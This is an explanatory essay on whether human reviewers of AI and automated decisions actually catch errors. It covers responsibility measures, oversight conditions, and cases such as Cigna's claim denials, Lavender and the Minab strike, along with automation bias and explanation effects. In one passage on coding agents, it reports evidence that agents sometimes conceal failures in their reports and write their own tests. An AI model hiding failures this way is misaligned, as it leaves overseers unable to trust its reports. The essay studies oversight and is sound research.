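People are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the predictions with what students did in a laboratory. Sixty students played quality inspectors, deciding whether each rectangle on a screen came from a shorter group (intact items) or a longer one (defective items). A red or green square showed a machine's verdict.

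The researchers made the task easier or harder by changing how much the lengths of the two groups overlapped. Every student worked with a weak machine that was right 69% of the time and a strong one that was right 87% of the time. With each machine, students did 50 practice trials and then 50 that counted.

| Student's own ability | Machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
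| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

In a second experiment, 30 students with weak ability used two strong machines. With the same machine as before, their share was 43%, again far above the predicted 12%. The other machine's threshold was set so low that it caught almost every defect but also flagged 65% of the intact items. With this machine, the students' share was 85%, compared with a predicted 73%. This supports the idea that people rely less on a machine set to priorities different from their own.

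Across the six conditions, the correlation between the predicted and measured shares was 0.98, so the formula ranks the conditions well. But its prediction was off by more than 30 percentage points for weak people working with a strong machine, which is the combination that matters most as AI systems improve.

Those students' decisions were also worse than the machine's alone, with a sensitivity of 2.0 compared with 2.3. They would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the coloured square, but their measured influence would then have been zero.

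*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a real job in which the best policy is to follow the machine's alerts. In the control room of an Israeli dairy, an alert indicates that a milk tank is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. Flushing a tank after a false alert ruins the milk. Only about one alert in 3,900 is false, whereas operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time.

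Even when the operator suspects that there is milk left, there is therefore about a 99.8% chance that the tank is empty. Going to look costs the dairy an average of 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty, while flushing a tank that still has milk costs about 5,040. The cheapest policy is to press the button every time, which gives the operator a share of zero. This is sensible, but it makes the check nominal, because the dairy would get the same results if the alert started the flush by itself.

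### Influence is not benefit

The entropy formula can't distinguish good judgement from slips, because it doesn't include the right answer. Suppose the person who follows the machine 98% of the time reviews 1,000 items, and the machine is wrong about 20 of them, at the same rate among flagged and unflagged items. If she overrides it on exactly those 20, no errors remain. If she instead presses the wrong button on 20 random items, she will on average correct less than one error and add almost 20, leaving about 39, but the formula gives 0.19 in both cases.

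The random reviewer from the loss table is an even clearer example. His rejections are unrelated to anything the machine found, so if Z records only whether an action went ahead, he gets the highest possible score, 1, even though he reduces a loss of £100,000 by only about £31.

At the other extreme, if a reviewer approves everything, there is no uncertainty about Z and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. We can avoid this by letting Z stand for the whole action, such as the supplier and amount of each payment. These vary, but the machine's proposal completely determines them, so the score is correctly zero.

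Better measures are possible when the right answers are available. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much a decision reveals about the truth. In one experiment, where the clues included whether a face flickered, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information available in principle. People's decisions contained about 15% when they worked alone and about 30% when they could see the AI's predictions. The AI helped them, but their final decisions still contained less than half as much information as its predictions.

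### When the reviewer almost never intervenes

A valuable reviewer can look useless in a test if the errors she catches are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is catastrophic and would cost £10 million, and she would catch 90% of these. Her review saves an average of £900 per action, before the cost of reviewing. But a replacement test on 1,000 logged actions has about a 90% chance of including no catastrophic actions, in which case it would show no benefit over automatic approval.

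The entropy measure doesn't account for how much harm an override prevents. If a machine flags 20% of items and a person overrides it once in 10,000 items, her share of the entropy in outcomes is about 0.002, whether the override prevented a small harm or a large one.

Baum and Laux describe this problem in their discussion of vetoes. When a person watches an output and rightly leaves it alone, she has no causal effect on it, even if she would have stopped a defective one. A log with no defective outputs contains no evidence of whether she would have stopped one, so the company has to plant some, as in the invoice example.

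*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends planting errors while also recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. The records are easier to collect, but a reviewer can spend five minutes on an invoice and still miss the fraud.

A small number of planted cases gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 7 out of 50, her estimated catch rate is 14%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 26%. With the costs in the loss table, and assuming we know her false-block rate exactly, the most a review could be worth is between £0.40 and £2.30. Fifty cases therefore aren't enough to decide whether to keep her if a review costs £1.

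### Measuring a single decision

After an accident, people want to know how much one decision contributed to it. The entropy measure can't be used for this because it requires the distribution of many decisions. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for a single case. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. The other estimates how reasonable the decision was, given what the person knew and the consequences of being wrong.

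In their example, an alert implies a 72% probability of a real problem, while a reviewer's own observation implies only 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. She dismisses the alert, but the problem is real. By their measures, nearly 80% of the information came from her, and dismissing the alert was entirely reasonable. A single miss or good catch is therefore weak evidence of a reviewer's value.

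Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers an older measure, based on how close a decision was to being pivotal. A decision is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make her decision pivotal. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is pivotal, so N is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was pivotal, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

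The degree of responsibility can disagree with the replacement test. Suppose the checker and the reviewer can each block a payment, and both block the same fraudulent one. The reviewer's decision would have been pivotal if the checker had let the payment through, so N is 1 and her degree of responsibility is 1/2. Under the replacement test, she gets no credit for this payment, because the checker would have stopped it anyway. The 1/2 reflects her role as a backup, which the replacement test on this log would miss. But it doesn't measure the value of that backup, which depends on how often the checker fails.

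Douer and Meyer object that the pivotality measure applies to one known set of actions and one outcome, whereas a designer needs an average over everything that could happen. Chockler and Halpern partly address this with a separate measure, "degree of blame", which averages responsibility over the situations a person thought possible. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and nobody knows which of them has the only live bullet, the marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

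*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) raises the different objection that 1/(N+1) ignores how many ways a person can be pivotal. Suppose a payment needs the signatures of the finance director and one of two managers, and none of them signs. One other person would have to sign before each person's signature mattered, so all three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But the payment always needs the director's signature, while either manager can sign in place of the other.

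The paper proposes the Shapley value instead, a standard method from game theory. Here, a person's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible signing orders in which their signature is the one that releases the payment. This gives the director 2/3 and each manager 1/6. Replacement tests would also rank the director above the managers, since the company could still pay its suppliers if it lost one manager, but not if it lost the director.

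## What does a reviewer need in order to catch errors?

A replacement test can show that a reviewer makes no difference, but not why. The finance reviewer may be letting frauds through because she never sees the delivery notes, because she has less than a minute per invoice, or because her manager complains whenever she holds up a payment. Each problem has a different remedy.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that later work has largely adopted. In their view, a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if she has:

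- **causal power**, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- **epistemic access**, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do about it;
- **self-control**, meaning that she can decide on an action and carry it out;
- **fitting intentions**, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests.

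On their account, the first three also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), repeats the list but changes the third condition. Sterz and colleagues require self-control, which a reviewer lacks when she is exhausted or so bored that her mind wanders. The EDPS instead requires "agency", which includes being able to override the system without fearing how her employer will respond. That version seems more useful for workplaces, where many reviewers are alert and able to reject an output but have good reason not to.

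*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the conditions for noticing a problem from those for acting on it. To notice a problem, the reviewer must have the relevant information available, detect the problem and interpret it correctly. To act on it, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible given its effort and cost. The paper also judges oversight by whether it reduces harm, while Sterz and colleagues define it by the state of the person. If the checker has already blocked every bad payment, a reviewer can meet Sterz and colleagues' definition without reducing harm.

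For a company staffing a checkpoint, the practical questions are what evidence the reviewer has, how much time, competence and authority she has, and whether she has a motive to use them.

### Evidence from outside the component under review

Suppose the checker and the reviewer can each block a payment. The checker misses 10% of wrong invoices and the reviewer misses 20%. If their errors are unrelated, the reviewer misses 20% of the wrong invoices the checker let through, so both miss 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of all wrong invoices. With 30 wrong invoices a month, or 360 a year, about 7 a year get past both.

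Now suppose that the reviewer sees only the checker's summary. Any wrong invoice that the checker missed looks normal there, so she misses it too. The joint miss rate is then 10%, or 36 invoices a year, the same as for the checker alone. Her check has become nominal, although her own miss rate is still 20%. Half of her misses are invoices that the checker also missed, and the other half are invoices that the checker blocks anyway.

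Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If p and q are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of miss, then:

joint miss rate = pq + ρ √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

With these numbers, the joint miss rate is 2% plus 12% times ρ. Even a correlation of 0.25 raises it to 5%, or 18 invoices a year. If the reviewer is best at the cases the checker misses most often, such as the invoice for the closed building site, the correlation can be slightly negative, which brings the rate below 2%.

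Even with her own copy of the invoice, the reviewer may make the same error as the checker, since a good forgery may fool both. Adding a second reviewer doesn't guarantee unrelated errors either. The EDPS describes two ways of having a second person check a decision: in sequence, where the second person sees what the first decided, and in parallel, where each decides without knowing the other's answer, so that the first verdict doesn't influence the second. But even in parallel, if both people look up the supplier in the same out-of-date database, they will make the same mistake.

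Programmers who review coding agents' work often depend on evidence from the agent itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports. If the agent also wrote the tests, a programmer who looks only at the results is in much the same position as the finance reviewer with the summary.

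The reviewer doesn't need to see everything, and Sterz and colleagues explicitly don't require perfect knowledge. For example, one call to a phone number the company already had on file may be enough to verify a changed bank account.

### Time

Suppose a proper check of an invoice takes six minutes, because the reviewer has to open the purchase order and the delivery note and compare the bank details. She has 120 hours a month for this work, or 7,200 minutes. The number of reviewers the company needs is:

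reviewers = invoices × minutes per invoice ÷ minutes each reviewer has

For a thousand invoices, this gives 0.83, so one reviewer can do the job with a little time to spare. If the planner starts proposing 10,000 payments a month, the result is 8.3, so the company needs nine reviewers.

| Invoices a month | Reviewers | Invoices per reviewer per hour | Time available for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 8 | 7 min 12 s |
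| 10,000 | 9 | 9 | 6 min 29 s |
| 10,000 | 1 | 83 | 43 s |

If the company keeps one reviewer, she has 43 seconds per invoice. She can still notice a strange amount, but she doesn't have time to open the other documents, so in practice she has lost the independent evidence too. She could instead spend the full six minutes on each of 1,200 invoices and approve the other 8,800 unread. If she picks the 1,200 at random, she will see about 36 of the 300 wrong invoices and catch about 29, so her catch rate falls from 80% to just under 10%. Her ability hasn't changed, and the company's policy still states that a person approves every payment.

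Reviewers can sometimes catch errors with very little time. Sterz and colleagues point out that a person who hits a stop button when a factory robot is about to strike a worker can be an effective overseer, even though she decides in a split second. She can see the danger directly, whereas a reviewer has to compare documents to spot invoice fraud.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation into claim reviews at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna's software compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses that justify the test or treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000.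 Former employees said the doctors didn't open patient files, and one former doctor said signing a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At six minutes each, it would take 30,000 hours, enough to occupy about 125 doctors for those two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, acknowledged that reviewing each denial manually would require many more doctors and said it would be inefficient.

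Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described the process as simple code matching, without AI, for about 50 low-cost procedures. It said that the review happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it, and that it denies less than 1% of all claims this way. In a fuller reply, Cigna said that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that medical directors do review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny claims. Neither statement gives a different figure for the time per claim. The dispute is still in court. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 patients asked a federal court in California to approve a class action for 3 million people.

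If the former employees are right, the doctors' signatures were a nominal check, because a doctor who doesn't open the file can only repeat the software's decision. ProPublica followed one patient, Nick van Terheyden, whose insurer, Cigna, refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside reviewer then read van Terheyden's medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. We can't tell from one case how many denials a real review would have reversed, and we couldn't tell from appeals either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

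### Lavender's 20 seconds

The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported in April 2024 on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source says that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and describes spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was male. The army reportedly didn't require officers to look at the intelligence behind the machine's choice. Fortune (2024) reports that Lavender's list held up to 37,000 people and that the army knew the system was right only about 90% of the time, but notes that the sources are unnamed and their claims unverified.

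At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10% of the names were wrong, the system would have marked 3,700 people by mistake. Confirming that a target is male can save only the women among them. A wrongly marked civilian man would pass this check however long the officer looked, so more time would have helped only if the officer had used it to examine other evidence.

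The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It describes the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denies that it is a list of people approved for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm for each one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, finds the two accounts partly compatible. They can be, because the directives set out what analysts must do, while the source described what officers did early in the war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the military's systems.

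### Human review before the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. US forces were using Maven, a system made by Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps planners choose targets.

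Little is known about how people reviewed this target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander for the region, says people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't show that an AI system decided to attack the school by itself. But a person can have final authority and still check a target only very briefly. More than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon in March whether a person had verified the target, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), and the Pentagon hasn't published an answer.

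The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many planners can work in parallel and some of the work may have happened beforehand.

Anonymous officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished investigation to reporters said planners had too little time and relied too much on AI, and that the units responsible for protecting civilians never reviewed the site. They also said some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials have also blamed people and old data rather than AI.

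If these accounts are right, reviewers lacked independent evidence at least as much as time. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as military. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site by 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Ten reviewers consulting the same database would probably have approved the same target. If staff relied on Maven to spot outdated data, while its maker considered this the customer's job, nobody was checking for it.

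### Competence

Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list of conditions because, they argue, a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, and the other conditions already cover both. Competence is still worth considering separately when choosing reviewers, because two people with the same screen and the same six minutes can get very different results.

In Gaube and colleagues' terms, an incompetent reviewer fails at detection or interpretation. The invoice screen may show that a supplier changed its bank account last week. A reviewer fails at detection if she overlooks the change, and at interpretation if she notices it but thinks it's routine because she doesn't know that fraudsters often pose as a supplier with a new account. Either way, her approvals and rejections have little to do with which invoices are wrong, and the company would do about as well with automatic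 approval.

The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes suggested unsafe cancer treatments. Its provider relied on doctors to catch the mistakes. The doctors were experts on cancer, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. A reviewer may therefore need to understand how the system tends to fail as well as the subject it works on. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing trainees real system errors so that they know what to look for.

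### Authority

Some reviewers can see an error but can't do much about it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to change a category. But according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Where a manager prohibits overrides, the adviser's review is only nominal, even if the software allows changes.

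Some reviewers never have the formal power to correct errors. In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in England, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, however well its members could judge the grading method.

Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. Sterz and colleagues argue that someone without causal power isn't morally responsible for the result, even if her job description makes it her duty. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. They also felt less knowledgeable, which suggests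 that a reviewer without authority may stop feeling able to judge.

### A motive to use it

A reviewer needs the motivation to stop errors as well as the ability. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers set targets for the number issued. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, since the employees had the power and understanding to override the system. That explanation may be too simple, because a volume target also leaves less time for careful checks.

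Cigna's medical directors likewise received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases. The scorecard is consistent with Cigna's statement that they had no incentive to deny claims, but it gave them a reason to be quick, and the quickest thing to do in that system was to sign.

A reviewer's other duties can also give them a motive to leave errors uncorrected. Sterz and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who has to correct a hiring system's unfair recommendations and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if correcting the unfairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper. The EDPS cites a study of 1,400 personnel and lending professionals, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*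 (2025) suggests making the work more satisfying, which could help with indifference but not with a conflict of interest.

Even a small penalty for rejecting can change what an honest reviewer does. Sterz and colleagues point out that people may leave a wrong output alone if they have to file a report after every override. Suppose, as in the earlier loss table, that a wrong payment costs the company £1,000 and a needless delay costs £10. The company then wants the reviewer to reject any payment with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong. But suppose she has to spend 20 minutes on a report for every rejection, and an average of 30 minutes explaining each wrong payment she approves. The average is that low because most wrong payments are never traced back to her. If she considers only her own time, she will reject a payment only when its chance of being wrong is above 20/30, or about 67%.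 Cutting the report to two minutes would lower her threshold to about 7%.

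## Why do reviewers approve errors they could have caught?

Reviewers miss errors even when the evidence is on the screen and they have the time and authority to act on it. One reason is that a machine's suggestion changes how people judge the evidence. Another is that attention falls when errors are rare.

### Following a wrong suggestion

**Automation bias**, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40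 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The table also compares good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done with no advice.

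*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* makes that comparison in a smaller experiment. Nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a bulge. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI's mark. The very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings either way. Automation bias can therefore produce false alarms as well as misses, and experience sometimes protects against it. With only nine readers, the experiment can't explain why experience protected these experts but not the ones reading mammograms.

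Warning reviewers that a system is unreliable doesn't necessarily stop them from approving its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice despite such a warning.

Deference is sometimes the best policy, as it was in the dairy's control room. It becomes a bias when a reviewer ignores evidence that should have changed her mind, which is hard for an observer to detect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with doctors training in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. But a doctor can make the same mistake independently, so we also need to know how often doctors make it without the AI.

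People may also be lenient with work from other people. Researchers at Boston University and Boston Consulting Group gave managers 20 minutes to check five business documents containing deliberate errors. They attributed the documents to an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる* reports that these labels did not significantly affect how many errors the 813 managers in the analysis caught.

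Managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts caught 17% fewer errors, in relative terms, when the author was called an "AI employee" instead of an "AI tool". They also asked for more checks by others. The researchers call this a "hot potato" effect, since each person passes the problem on. But only 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked at such companies. If the share was similar in the experiment, the result is based on fewer than 200 people.

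### Seeing the answer first

**Anchoring** is the tendency of people's judgements to shift toward a number or answer they saw beforehand. In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the answer.

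Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own. In the invoice pipeline, a reviewer who sees a proposed payment of £4,800 will probably ask whether £4,800 looks reasonable. If she had started from the delivery note, she might have arrived at £3,900. Anchoring may also be one reason why telling clinicians that a system is unreliable doesn't stop them following it, since they have still seen its suggestion even if the warning lowers their trust in it.

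People can also count the same evidence twice. In an interview with MIT IDE, the researcher Alex Moehring says that people fail to account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks an invoice is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a delivery note makes her 90% sure that it is right. She then sees that the planner, which she also considers 90% reliable, proposed paying it. If the planner used independent evidence, she could multiply the odds, 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, and be about 99% sure. If the planner only read the same delivery note, she should still be 90% sure. If she treats its proposal as independent in that case, she underestimates the risk of error by a factor of about eight.

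### Long sessions and rare errors

Watching for something that rarely happens is tiring. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. People reviewing coding agents' actions also catch fewer dangerous ones as a session goes on.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short sessions, which is known as the **low-prevalence effect**. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

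If the invoice planner improves and makes 3 mistakes per thousand invoices instead of 30, the reviewer will have fewer errors to catch, but she will probably catch a smaller share of them. For the same reason, a company that tests her by planting errors in half of the invoices may see her do much better than she would in normal work, where 3% or fewer are wrong.

An automated checker that decides what reaches the reviewer can cause a similar shift. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* discusses using AI to sort mammograms by how likely they are to show cancer, and warns that reading a list with more cancers than usual may unconsciously change a radiologist's threshold for calling an image suspicious.

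Rare errors also make it expensive to reward careful checking. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, it gets harder and more costly to motivate the people overseeing it. Suppose a proper check costs the reviewer £3 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, and the company pays her only for errors she catches. The payment must then be at least:

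payment per caught error = cost of a check ÷ (error rate × catch rate)

This is £125 if 3% of invoices are wrong, and £1,250 if 0.3% are. The company could pay her for each check instead, but it would then need a way to know that she had actually looked.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people try less hard when they work with a better AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job applications for mathematical ability. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's summary that recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality one. If so, improving the AI in a pipeline can make the human review worse, and a company that tests only the AI won't notice.

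### Explanations can make reviewers more compliant

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving reviewers the machine's reasons helps them spot the bad ones. In a real competition, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 health projects should advance to the next round. Some worked without AI, some saw pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, and some saw the recommendations with a written rationale.

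Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, and the effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. When the AI explained its recommendations, evaluators agreed with it more often but did not make better decisions. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, these explanations made no significant difference when the AI failed a project on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. Experts were affected about as much as non-experts.

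These rationales also don't show how GPT-4 reached its recommendation. It generates both by producing plausible text, so a fluent rationale can accompany a bad recommendation.

The 2025 paper reports that evaluators did better with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the 2026 version finds that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person rightly rejects the AI's advice, and led evaluators to turn down more projects that an independent expert panel would have advanced. This is a serious problem for a human checkpoint, because productive overrides are how a reviewer improves on the AI's recommendations.

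In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people played hiring managers and saw either no AI reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. Seeing the reasoning raised their trust but made them use less of what only they knew. If the finance reviewer knows that a building site closed in March, she may set that knowledge aside after reading a long, confident justification for the invoice.

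*From Text to Trust* (2025) found no significant improvement in people's decisions when a language model analysed each feature of the case for them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point to evidence that the reasoning a model displays doesn't faithfully represent how it reached its answer. A reviewer who checks that reasoning carefully may therefore not be checking the process that produced the answer.

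Some people prefer not to see an AI's explanation. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School asked participants to act as loan officers and review real applications for $10,000 loans. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) reports that they often declined to learn why an AI had marked one applicant as riskier than another, although the explanation might have revealed whether race or gender played a part. They were more likely to decline when their bonuses depended on repayment. They seem to have been avoiding an uncomfortable choice more than failing to pay attention.

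Explanations do sometimes help. DHInsights describes a medical experiment in which a language model's explanations didn't significantly improve physicians' accuracy, but did make their confidence better match whether they were right. That could be useful in a pipeline where uncertain reviewers can ask for a second opinion. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which explanations about fairness made people's decisions fairer. The researchers simulated both the AI and its explanations, which let them control how much bias each recommendation conveyed, but they accept that this limits how far the result generalises to real systems.

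An explanation seems to help when it gives the reviewer something to check or draws her attention to a particular kind of error. A general argument for the machine's answer mostly makes her more likely to accept it. The innovation experiment provides weak evidence of this too. When the AI failed a project on objective criteria, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to override its decision, especially if they had seen a rationale. But we don't know whether the extra clicking caused their doubts or their doubts caused the clicking.

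### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can fail to correct a machine's errors even when they often disagree with it. In the European Commission's experiment on discrimination, which the EDPS cites, reviewers rejected plenty of the machine's advice but did not correct its bias.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well. Some worked alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers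 told people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, despite this warning. Without AI, they favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove nationality bias.

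Yet the professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as **algorithm aversion**, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more when its recommendations matched those preferences.

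These reviewers substantially constrained the system, since automatically approving the AI's choices would have produced very different results. But they gave up money by rejecting useful advice, and they let the AI's bias influence their decisions.

Other reviewers follow biased advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran a résumé-screening experiment with 528 people. Participants with no AI or an unbiased one chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. The two experiments used different tasks and presented the AI's advice differently, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. Neither experiment supports the idea that adding a person will remove a machine's bias.

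People's willingness to take AI advice also depends on the task. MIT Sloan's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025), which discusses a review pooling many earlier studies, reports that people often prefer human decisions even when AI performs better, but readily use AI for tasks such as forecasting stocks. A company therefore can't assume that its reviewers will trust AI too much, and training that makes people more suspicious could worsen the judgment of a reviewer who is already reluctant to accept AI advice.

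### The irony of automation

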